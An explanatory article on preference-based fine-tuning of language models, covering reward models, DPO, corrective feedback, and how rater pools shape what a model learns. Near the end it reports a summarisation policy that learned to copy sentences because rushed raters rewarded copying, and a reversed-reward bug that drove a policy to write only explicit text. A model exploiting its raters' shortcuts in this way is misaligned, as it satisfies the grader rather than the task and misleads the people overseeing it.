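# Structuring human corrective feedback for preference-based fine-tuning of language models

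## How human judgements become training signals

Preference-based fine-tuning methods adjust a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply them late in a model's development, after training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. A model with only that earlier training continues a prompt in whatever way its training text makes likely, which may be helpful, rude or false. Nobody has found a formula for a good answer that a developer could train on directly, but people can often tell which of two answers is better, and with less effort than writing a good one would take. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this gap between judging and writing as a core reason why preference data works so well.

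The people who judge are called raters, and the model being trained is called the policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and adjusts according to the reward it receives. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its best-known early version for general instructions, which produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

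### One prompt through the process

A policy that has learned to imitate human-written answers through supervised fine-tuning might be given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old". It generates two different answers by random sampling. Answer A begins with people going to the moon, and answer B begins by explaining that the moon is a satellite. A rater reads both and picks A. The developer then stores a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers and a label marking A as better.

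The pair does not include the rater's reason for preferring A. B may have been too technical or too long, or A may have had a nicer first line. As Lambert points out, the label means only that A is better than the alternative on the screen, and both answers may be wrong.

Real projects gather many such pairs at once. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Their reward-model dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same ranking are very similar, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They therefore fed in all the pairs from each prompt as one unit.

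The last step is to train the policy. A developer can train a scoring model on the pairs and then train the policy using its scores, or train the policy on the pairs directly. Both methods are based on the same formula.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is a model trained on human judgements to score answers. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, so that the output is one number instead of a prediction of the next token. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

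P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point above B, the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 88% when A is two points ahead, and 95% when A is three points ahead.

Training uses this formula to fit the scores to choices that raters have already made. The loss for each pair, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the push on the score gap has a strength of 0.27. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the push has a strength of 0.73. Choices to which the model gave a low probability therefore move the scores most, whether the rater was careful or careless.

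The predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves. They shifted the scores so that the answers their raters had written averaged zero.

The formula also assumes a single scale of quality and treats any departure from it as chance. A gap of one point could describe a hundred raters, of whom 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or a single rater who wavers and picks A about three times in four. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons also fail to record how strong a preference is. A rater who finds B slightly dull and one who finds it dangerous produce the same label.

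### From scores to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to earn high scores, but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the supervised model from which training started:

maximise: average r(y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

Here y is an answer that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(policy(y)/reference(y)). The number β controls how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers like the reference model's, and its scores become unreliable far from them. The penalty also helps stop the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. In practice, the policy generates an answer, the reward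 model scores it, a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats.

This objective has an exact best solution for each prompt:

policy(y) is proportional to reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and A scores one point higher. With β at 1, the best policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the 73% preference for A in the Bradley-Terry formula. The ratio rises to 7.4 with β at 0.5 and to about 22,000 with β at 0.1. A weak penalty therefore makes the policy choose A over B almost always, even though 27 in 100 raters did not prefer A.

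The reference model's term also limits what training can change. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the answer's score. An extremely rare answer may never appear during training, so the reward model may never score it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, makes the general point that a behaviour has to appear often enough in the model's own outputs before reinforcement can amplify it.

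### Training on the pairs directly

Running a reward model and a reinforcement learning loop is expensive and sometimes unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. Their method, DPO, starts from the best solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(policy(y)/reference(y)) + β log Z

Z is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to one prompt, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a pair in which the rater chose A:

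loss = −log σ( β log(policy(A)/reference(A)) − β log(policy(B)/reference(B)) )

The ratio policy(A)/reference(A) measures how much more likely A has become since training began. Its logarithm, multiplied by β, is A's score, and the second term is B's score, calculated the same way. The Bradley-Terry curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the rater chooses A. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

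At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both terms are zero, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Each update then raises A's probability relative to B's, more strongly when the policy misorders the pair more badly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and at single-turn dialogue.

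DPO is convenient, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward model to score the policy's current outputs. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO for this reason.

### What a bare choice leaves out

Raters who give corrective feedback explain what is wrong with an answer or how to change it, as well as whether it is good. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, gives the example of a translation system that receives a Portuguese sentence meaning that the best food in the world is Portuguese, and returns "The worst food in the world are Portuguese." One rater might score the translation 0.7. Another might mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. A third might replace the two words with "best" and "is".

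The number doesn't show where the fault lies, and neither would a choice between this translation and another. From choices alone, the reward model needs many pairs to learn that reversing the meaning matters more than a minor grammar mistake. The marked errors contain that information in a single judgement. A critique, which is a rater's written statement of an answer's faults or merits, can do the same for omissions. In the survey's example, a one-line summary of a text on artificial intelligence receives the comment "Misses the ethical concerns."

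Detail of this kind takes more work to collect, and the losses above cannot use it because they take only a winner and a loser as input. Developers often discard even the modest extra information they do collect. Lambert recounts that in early work at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred. Corrective feedback is useful only if the developer can convert it into something the policy can learn from, such as a pair made of the original answer and the rater's rewrite.

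### When a later judgement overturns an earlier one

Feedback is monotonic when each new judgement only adds to earlier conclusions, as when a host who knows that a guest likes spicy food learns that she also likes garlic. It is non-monotonic when a new judgement withdraws or reverses an earlier conclusion, as when the host learns that it was the guest's sister who liked spicy food.

An exception is a narrower kind of change. If the guest likes spicy food except at breakfast, the earlier conclusion still holds but applies to fewer meals.

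Standard preference training has no way to withdraw an earlier judgement. Suppose one rater prefers answer A, and a second prefers B after noticing that A names the wrong astronauts. On these two pairs alone, the loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores, which gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If three earlier raters had chosen A, the best fit would still favour A at 75%. The correction counts as one vote against three, although the fourth rater saw an error that the others missed. The same is true of DPO, which uses the same formula. To make the later judgement replace the earlier ones, the developer has to change the data or its weights. Doing this automatically is risky because some reversals come from raters who would simply answer differently on another day.

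### Human feedback in 2026

Human choices are now one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers train against that check, and *What Broke & Why* reports that such work often skips preference tuning. For other tasks, models do more of the judging. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes replacing conventional reward models on hard-to-check tasks with the policy itself, which grades answers against written rubrics. It reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* used no new human labels. Its preference stage took prompts from a public dataset of human comparisons, did not train on the dataset's human labels, and used an openly available reward model for scoring.

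People are still involved in the process. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from earlier models, user interactions and material made with experienced professionals, but does not mention preference labels. According to Lambert, the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and these documents do not give it.

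Some human judgements train the policy indirectly. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people compare pairs of research reports, and their choices train a model that writes grading rubrics. The model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the preferred report above the rejected one. The rubrics are then used to grade new reports that no person has read. A small number of judgements can therefore affect the grades of many answers, which probably makes a mistaken or outdated judgement more harmful, since the grader can repeat it. Using an AI judge from the start does not remove the problem, because the policy may inherit the judge's biases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns.

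### The decisions in order

A developer who collects human judgements must first decide whose to collect. Contractors, primary-school teachers and parents might not agree on how to explain the moon landing, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers. The developer then decides whether to collect the judgements as choices, ratings, marked passages, critiques or rewrites. When judgements conflict, the developer needs a way to tell which conflicts to trust as corrections. Each trusted correction needs a record of which earlier judgements it cancels and which it only limits. Finally, the developer has to retrain the model, because changing a label in a dataset does not change a policy that has already learned from the old one.

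## What a small group of raters teaches a model

A rater pool, meaning all the people whose judgements go into one training dataset, may not reflect the target population, the people it should represent. A small pool may have unusual preferences by chance. A pool of any size may also differ from the target population because of how the developer recruited it. Hiring more people through the same channel reduces the effect of chance but not that difference. Chance can also skew the judgements from a large pool if a few raters supply most of them.

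The cleanest way to measure these effects would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, answers and number of judgements, changing only the raters. That is expensive, so most studies only compare people's ratings or train a reward model on them. Neither method directly shows what a policy would learn. Two groups may score answers differently but rank them in the same order, which produces identical preference pairs. A small difference in ratings may also grow during training if the penalty for diverging from the reference model is weak.

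### Forty contractors and twenty crowdworkers

Ouyang and colleagues found InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They gave applicants a screening test and kept those who were good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They then trained the raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They chose raters for skill rather than for how well they represented the public, and the judgements reflected OpenAI's instructions as well as the raters' own tastes.

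The team hired a second group of raters from the same vendors to test whether the policy had learned only the training raters' preferences. The second group took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training raters did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training raters, so screening had not produced an unusually like-minded group.

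This makes it unlikely that InstructGPT's advantage depended on the quirks of 40 individuals. But a preference shared by everyone who does this kind of work on these platforms would have appeared in both groups and gone unnoticed. Both groups also judged the same trained policy. No second policy was trained on different people's judgements, so the test shows how widely people liked the result but gives little evidence of what a model would have learned from another pool of raters.

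Anthropic's early data was divided less evenly among raters. Crowdworkers talked to a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Roughly 20 of these workers supplied about 80% of the data, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts 115 raters and 169,352 comparisons in the public version. If both papers describe the same data, the 20 averaged about 6,800 comparisons each and the others about 360.

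Anthropic checked its busiest workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, conjecturing that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not rely on whether the workers agreed about which answers were helpful or harmless, so a fluent writer with odd preferences could have passed.

One could test whether the concentration of comparisons among a few raters changed the policy by retraining without the busiest raters or with each rater weighted equally. Outsiders cannot do this with the public data, because it does not identify who made each comparison. They also cannot compare the busiest raters' judgments with those of other raters on the same prompts, because only one person judged each prompt.

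### How much luck matters in a small pool

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does record who gave each rating. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, and most then held six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the participant, and two were about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, from a set of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers.

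The British and American participants roughly matched their countries' censuses on age, gender and ethnicity, which let the researchers simulate smaller pools. They drew many random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 Americans, picked the model with the highest average rating in each group, and calculated how much the full American sample liked that model.

Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider sample liked less. This is expected, because if 60% of a population prefers answer A, a random group of ten will have a majority for answer B about one time in six. Chance also affected larger groups. In a related analysis of the whole dataset, random samples of 100 people still spread their support fairly evenly over the ten leading models, so different samples could easily pick different winners.

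These results concern only ratings. The groups chose among finished models, and nobody trained a model on their feedback. A choice is all-or-nothing, so one unlucky draw can change the whole outcome, whereas a reward model combines thousands of judgements on different prompts, and some of the errors probably cancel. The simulation is good evidence that ten people are a risky sample, but it doesn't show how many raters a training run needs.

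Some evidence for reward models comes from artificial raters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) presents a reward model that learns common features of people's preferences from many raters, then adapts to a new person who has ranked about 30 examples. Its performance improved as the number of training raters grew. The researchers generated the raters so they could control their number and how much they differed. Real people are less consistent and have preferences that are harder to describe, so the direction of this result is more useful than its size.

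A larger pool of raters identifies the most popular option more reliably, but some people will still prefer another. In Kirk and colleagues' American sample, even the best model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

### Raters who differ from the population

The same simulation included groups of 100 drawn only from men, only from white people or only from people aged 45 and over. Groups of men tended to choose models that Americans as a whole liked less than those chosen by mixed groups. White-only groups chose models that suited the full American sample slightly better than those chosen by representative groups of the same size, but left non-white participants worse off. Perhaps a more uniform group settles more reliably on the majority's favourite. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have judged the white-only groups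 better.

Where participants lived also seemed to affect the rankings. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of that movement is surely due to chance, because each regional group is much smaller than the whole sample. Some may be due to differences in what people discussed, since participants chose their own topics and one model was much better liked on controversial subjects than on everyday ones.

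Differences in topic do not fully explain why people preferred different answers. The researchers searched for clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people. One cluster, around the prompt "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and people still preferred different answers to the same question. What people asked about varied less by background than one might guess, since 84% of the clusters were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would make them.

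Chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", and some commentators have blamed recruited raters in Africa, whose English might use those words more. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence in two stages. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after, continue 9,853 abstracts of medical papers. The word "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. The later version had also received instruction tuning and safety training, so the comparison alone does not prove that raters caused the increase.

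They then produced pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the words that the later version used more often and one with few. They recruited 400 people from the Global South because AI companies often hire raters there, and 90% of the recruits were in Africa. After removing people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave up, they had 4,039 choices. Raters picked the abstract with more of those more frequent words 52.4% of the time.

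A reader looking through the ratings would never notice such a small preference, but training could still make it visible. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1. If the reference model is equally likely to write either version and the penalty β is 0.1, the best policy produces the version with more of those words about 2.6 times as often as the other. This is only what the formula implies, since Juzek and Ward did not train a policy on their ratings.

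The study had no comparison group, so it does not support the suspicion about African English. Readers in London or Ohio might have shown the same slight preference. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young, and that people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality wherever they live. The preference also wasn't uniform. On pairs where the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time.

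The makeup of a rater pool depends on who is excluded as well as who is recruited. In this experiment, Juzek and Ward discarded 187 of their 400 participants. Such quality checks are necessary, but the patient and careful people who remain may not like the same answers as everybody else.

### What different datasets reward

If pools of raters differ, the datasets built from their judgments should reward different things. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and took the difference between the two answers in a pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such numbers into a few recurring features, to find how answers typically differed. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they used a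 regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

Across the datasets, people preferred direct, relevant answers, and they preferred headings and lists to plain paragraphs. Other preferences conflicted. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users rewarded slang, which PRISM's participants disliked. A developer who mixes several public datasets, as many do, may be training on contradictory preferences without knowing it.

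The datasets also have different prompts, answers and instructions, so these differences can't be attributed to the raters alone. Anthropic told its crowdworkers what to reward, while LMArena's visitors used their own criteria. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A more likely explanation is that the prompts hadn't asked about sustainability. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark sustainability down where it is relevant.

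Most of this analysis measures the labels, but in one experiment the researchers trained a reward model on LMArena votes. It scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, because visitors had so often voted for the harmful answer over the refusal. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on other kinds of test barely changed.

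Anthropic's 20 most active crowdworkers probably made several thousand comparisons each, far more than the 1,000 labels that were enough to change how this reward model handled safety. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Movva and colleagues picked the labels that mattered most for one behaviour, while a rater's judgements cover many subjects. But a busy rater with a firm and unusual view on one kind of request could plausibly supply enough labels to teach the model that view.

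### Preferences that the answers don't let people express

Raters can only choose among the answers on the screen. Zhang and colleagues argue that these answers are often so alike that it hardly matters who the raters are. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, a devout rater and an atheist may well choose the same one, and the dataset will record that they agree.

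The researchers compared models with 15,000 participants, recruited by the polling company YouGov and nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, each participant chose among four answers, some of which expressed opposing values. The researchers used two contrasts that summarise much of the variation in surveys of values around the world: tradition and religion versus secular reasoning, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

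People within every country varied widely in whether they held traditional or secular values and whether they favoured security or self-expression. But the English answers of the 21 language models clustered around secular and self-expressive values, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When the researchers randomly sampled four answers from one model, as is usual, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values and 30% included one that favoured security. In the other 85% of sets, even a pool made up entirely of traditionally minded people could not have shown their preference, because they had no traditional answer to choose.

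To find out whether this limits training, the team replaced the human raters with a judge based on GPT-4o that always chose the answer that better fitted one value. They used its choices to fine-tune two Llama models, with DPO among other methods. When the judge chose between randomly sampled answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the desired value more than the originals did only about half the time, as chance would predict. Using answers from 21 different models hardly helped. The team then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", and fine-tuning on choices among those raised the figure to between 70% and 90%.

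The experiment tested trained policies, so its evidence about candidate answers is direct. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the percentages depend on how it interprets each value, but this applies equally to both kinds of answer set. The experiment did not compare groups of human raters, but it suggests that a broad pool of raters may be a waste of money if the model's answers are all similar.

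The team then collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons between deliberately varied answers, made by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the data records which rater made each choice. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. Outsiders can therefore separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts, which Anthropic's data does not allow.

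Movva and colleagues used these identifiers to find the preference that divided raters most, which was formatting. Most raters liked bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting a statistical model to each rater's taste in formatting improved its predictions of that rater's other choices by about 1% at most.

### Policies trained on different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct experiment in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, where they trained separate policies on feedback from different groups of people and compared the results.

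The 1,095 participants lived in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts, all from a model without safety training, for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Some ratings differed between demographic groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants.

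Most of the comparisons, however, found no significant effect. German and American participants did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Political views and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, and gender had none on ratings of emotional awareness. Of the 70 demographic effects estimated, seven were statistically significant, when three or four would be expected by chance. Four of the seven were strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the smaller groups had so few members that the study could have missed real differences.

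In the training experiment, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from two groups, such as women and men, and used DPO to fine-tune one copy of a model on each group's ratings. They did this with seven base models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the fine-tuned models' answers on scales from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

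Policies trained on ratings from groups that were more lenient about a quality did worse on that quality, which is consistent with the ratings. The effects were also narrow. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and training on liberals' emotional awareness ratings did not significantly change toxicity.

In this study, who did the rating had a measurable but modest effect on the policy. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, and the 0.035 gap between the women's and men's policies was about a seventh of that. The choice of algorithm mattered more than who did the rating. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 0.020.

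Even that conclusion calls for caution. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but its ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to one group's than another's. A policy trained on Black participants' ratings might score lower with GPT-4o-mini and higher with Black users, so a fair test would have asked Black users to rate its answers.

The gap between groups may also partly reflect which participants happened to be recruited. Using seven base models guards against the oddities of any one of them, but all seven were trained on feedback from the same participants. Only 138 participants were Black, and a different 138 might have given different feedback. Training policies on two random halves of the same group would show how large a gap arises by chance, and therefore how much of the gap between groups reflects a difference between them.

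### Disagreement inside the pool

Members of the same group disagreed with each other a great deal. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the groups' toxicity ratings scored between 0.33 and 0.44. Across the whole study, where about three people rated each answer, they gave differing ratings roughly 85% of the time. What the pool taught therefore depended partly on how the researchers combined its ratings. Ali and colleagues tried five ways:

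| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should preserve it. The last row supports this only weakly, because requiring unanimity discarded most of the data, and a policy trained on so few examples would probably have improved less anyway. Keeping every rating also gives the policy more training examples than keeping one per answer.

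The comparison between averages and majority votes is more convincing, since both leave one rating per answer. Three raters using a five-point scale will often choose three different points, and the researchers broke these ties at random. That may be why majority voting did little better than using a single rater. Averaging uses all three opinions, and it came close to matching the full set of ratings. A developer who pays for a varied pool of raters can lose much of the information they provide by taking a majority vote.

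## Choosing raters and combining their judgements

When raters disagree, a developer can average their scores, take a majority vote or overrule them all. Any of these may be right, depending on why the developer asked the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide how the model behaves because they represent the people it affects.

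A developer can find out which role the raters have by imagining a disagreement with them. A developer who would simply correct the raters is using them as an extension. One who would reconsider the question is treating their judgements as evidence, and one who would comply while still disagreeing has given them authority. Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | How to treat disagreement |
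|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits our policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels | As error, so a majority vote usually suffices |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether informed raters agree | As error, so a majority vote usually suffices |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not use agreement as a test | As part of the finding, so keep the proportions |
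| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to say this? | Do not use agreement as a test | By a rule that participants could accept as fair |

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly because their judgements agreed with those of its researchers. This made sense because the raters' job was to apply OpenAI's standards. The same screening would bias a study of what the public finds offensive, because it would exclude members of the public who disagreed with the researchers.

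### A medical prompt and a political one

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child. Coyne treats the accuracy of a dosage as a factual question to be settled by evidence. The developer should therefore recruit pharmacists or doctors, ask them whether the dose is correct, and investigate when they disagree. A representative sample of the public would mostly guess. Even among pharmacists, a majority vote is only a fallback, since one who cites a new safety warning may be right when three who haven't read it disagree.

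Raters can also judge the same answer on its tone and on whether it urges the parent to call a doctor. The pharmacists know about doses, but they are no better qualified than anyone else to decide how chatty the model should be. Coyne would leave style largely to the designers and recommends splitting judgements into separate qualities, each with its own raters and instructions. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each quality when they conflict.

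Coyne's political example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns this choice to raters with authority because it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This works only if the developer keeps the choice separate from the factual question of who won. A representative sample could reasonably decide whether the model discusses elections, but its vote could not change the election result. The developer still keeps a good deal of power by deciding which questions go to a vote.

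Some combinations of roles make sense. A jury, for example, has authority partly because its members are randomly chosen, and people also expect it to find the truth. But a developer cannot give a representative sample authority and then remove members who disagree with the designers. Coyne warns that a company could advertise such a process as the public's decision, appearing to shift responsibility for harmful answers while keeping control of them.

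A vague instruction can accidentally mix the roles. If raters are told only to reward "harmless" answers, one may apply company policy, another her own view, and a third what she thinks her neighbours would say. Some of their disagreement will come from reading the instruction differently.

### Lessons from two early summarisation projects

A single missing instruction to raters can matter a lot, as OpenAI found when it trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Raters hired through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions asked for summaries that were useful, accurate and clear on their own, and told them to penalise information that was not in the original text, but did not mention copying.

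After training on 60,000 comparisons, the policy copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences.

The raters had followed their instructions on accuracy. The researchers found 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But the researchers suspected that some raters were working faster by treating copied sentences as a sign of accuracy. The raters matched a researcher's choice only about 40% of the time. Two researchers matched each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. New labels went into training almost immediately, so the reward model could learn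 from a careless rater's labels before anyone noticed the problem.

An overlapping team changed the procedure the following year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them, and paid raters by the hour instead of by the comparison. The new instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with the researchers by video.

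On one set of comparisons, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because raters now chose between two summaries and would have agreed half the time by guessing. The resulting policy was also better. It had 1.3 billion parameters, and its summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The team had also changed the models and the training, so the improvement cannot be attributed to closer contact with raters alone.

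Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether raters' standards drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one unchanging model. A change in how often raters preferred the human-written ones would have suggested drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

High agreement between raters does not always mean the data is good. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises readers to treat this figure with caution. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague. This deference matters much more if the developer wants several independent opinions than if everyone is meant to apply the designers' standard.

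Ziegler and colleagues also suggested asking raters to describe a fault or propose a correction, instead of choosing among four flawed summaries. Choosing forces a rater to decide whether an omission is worse than a clumsy sentence. Two raters may disagree about which fault is worse and still accept that both are real.

They also suggested letting raters stop a training run. A coding error had once reversed the reward while the researchers slept. The instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write nothing else, and the raters had no way to raise the alarm.

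### How many raters are enough

Suppose a developer wants to know how highly the target population would rate blunt refusals on a scale from 0 to 100. Each label combines what the average person thinks, how far this rater's taste differs from the average, and the rater's momentary inconsistency:

label = population average + rater's leaning + noise

Let s_between be the standard deviation of the leanings, which measures how much raters differ from each other, and s_within that of the noise. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by how many there are. If R randomly drawn raters give n labels each, the average contains R separate leanings but R × n separate pieces of noise. Therefore:

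variance of the mean = s_between²/R + s_within²/(R × n)

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the pool's average and the population's. The table assumes that the developer buys 10,000 labels, that raters' leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Raters | Labels from each | Variance from leanings | Variance from noise | Standard error |
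|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 5.00 | 0.04 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

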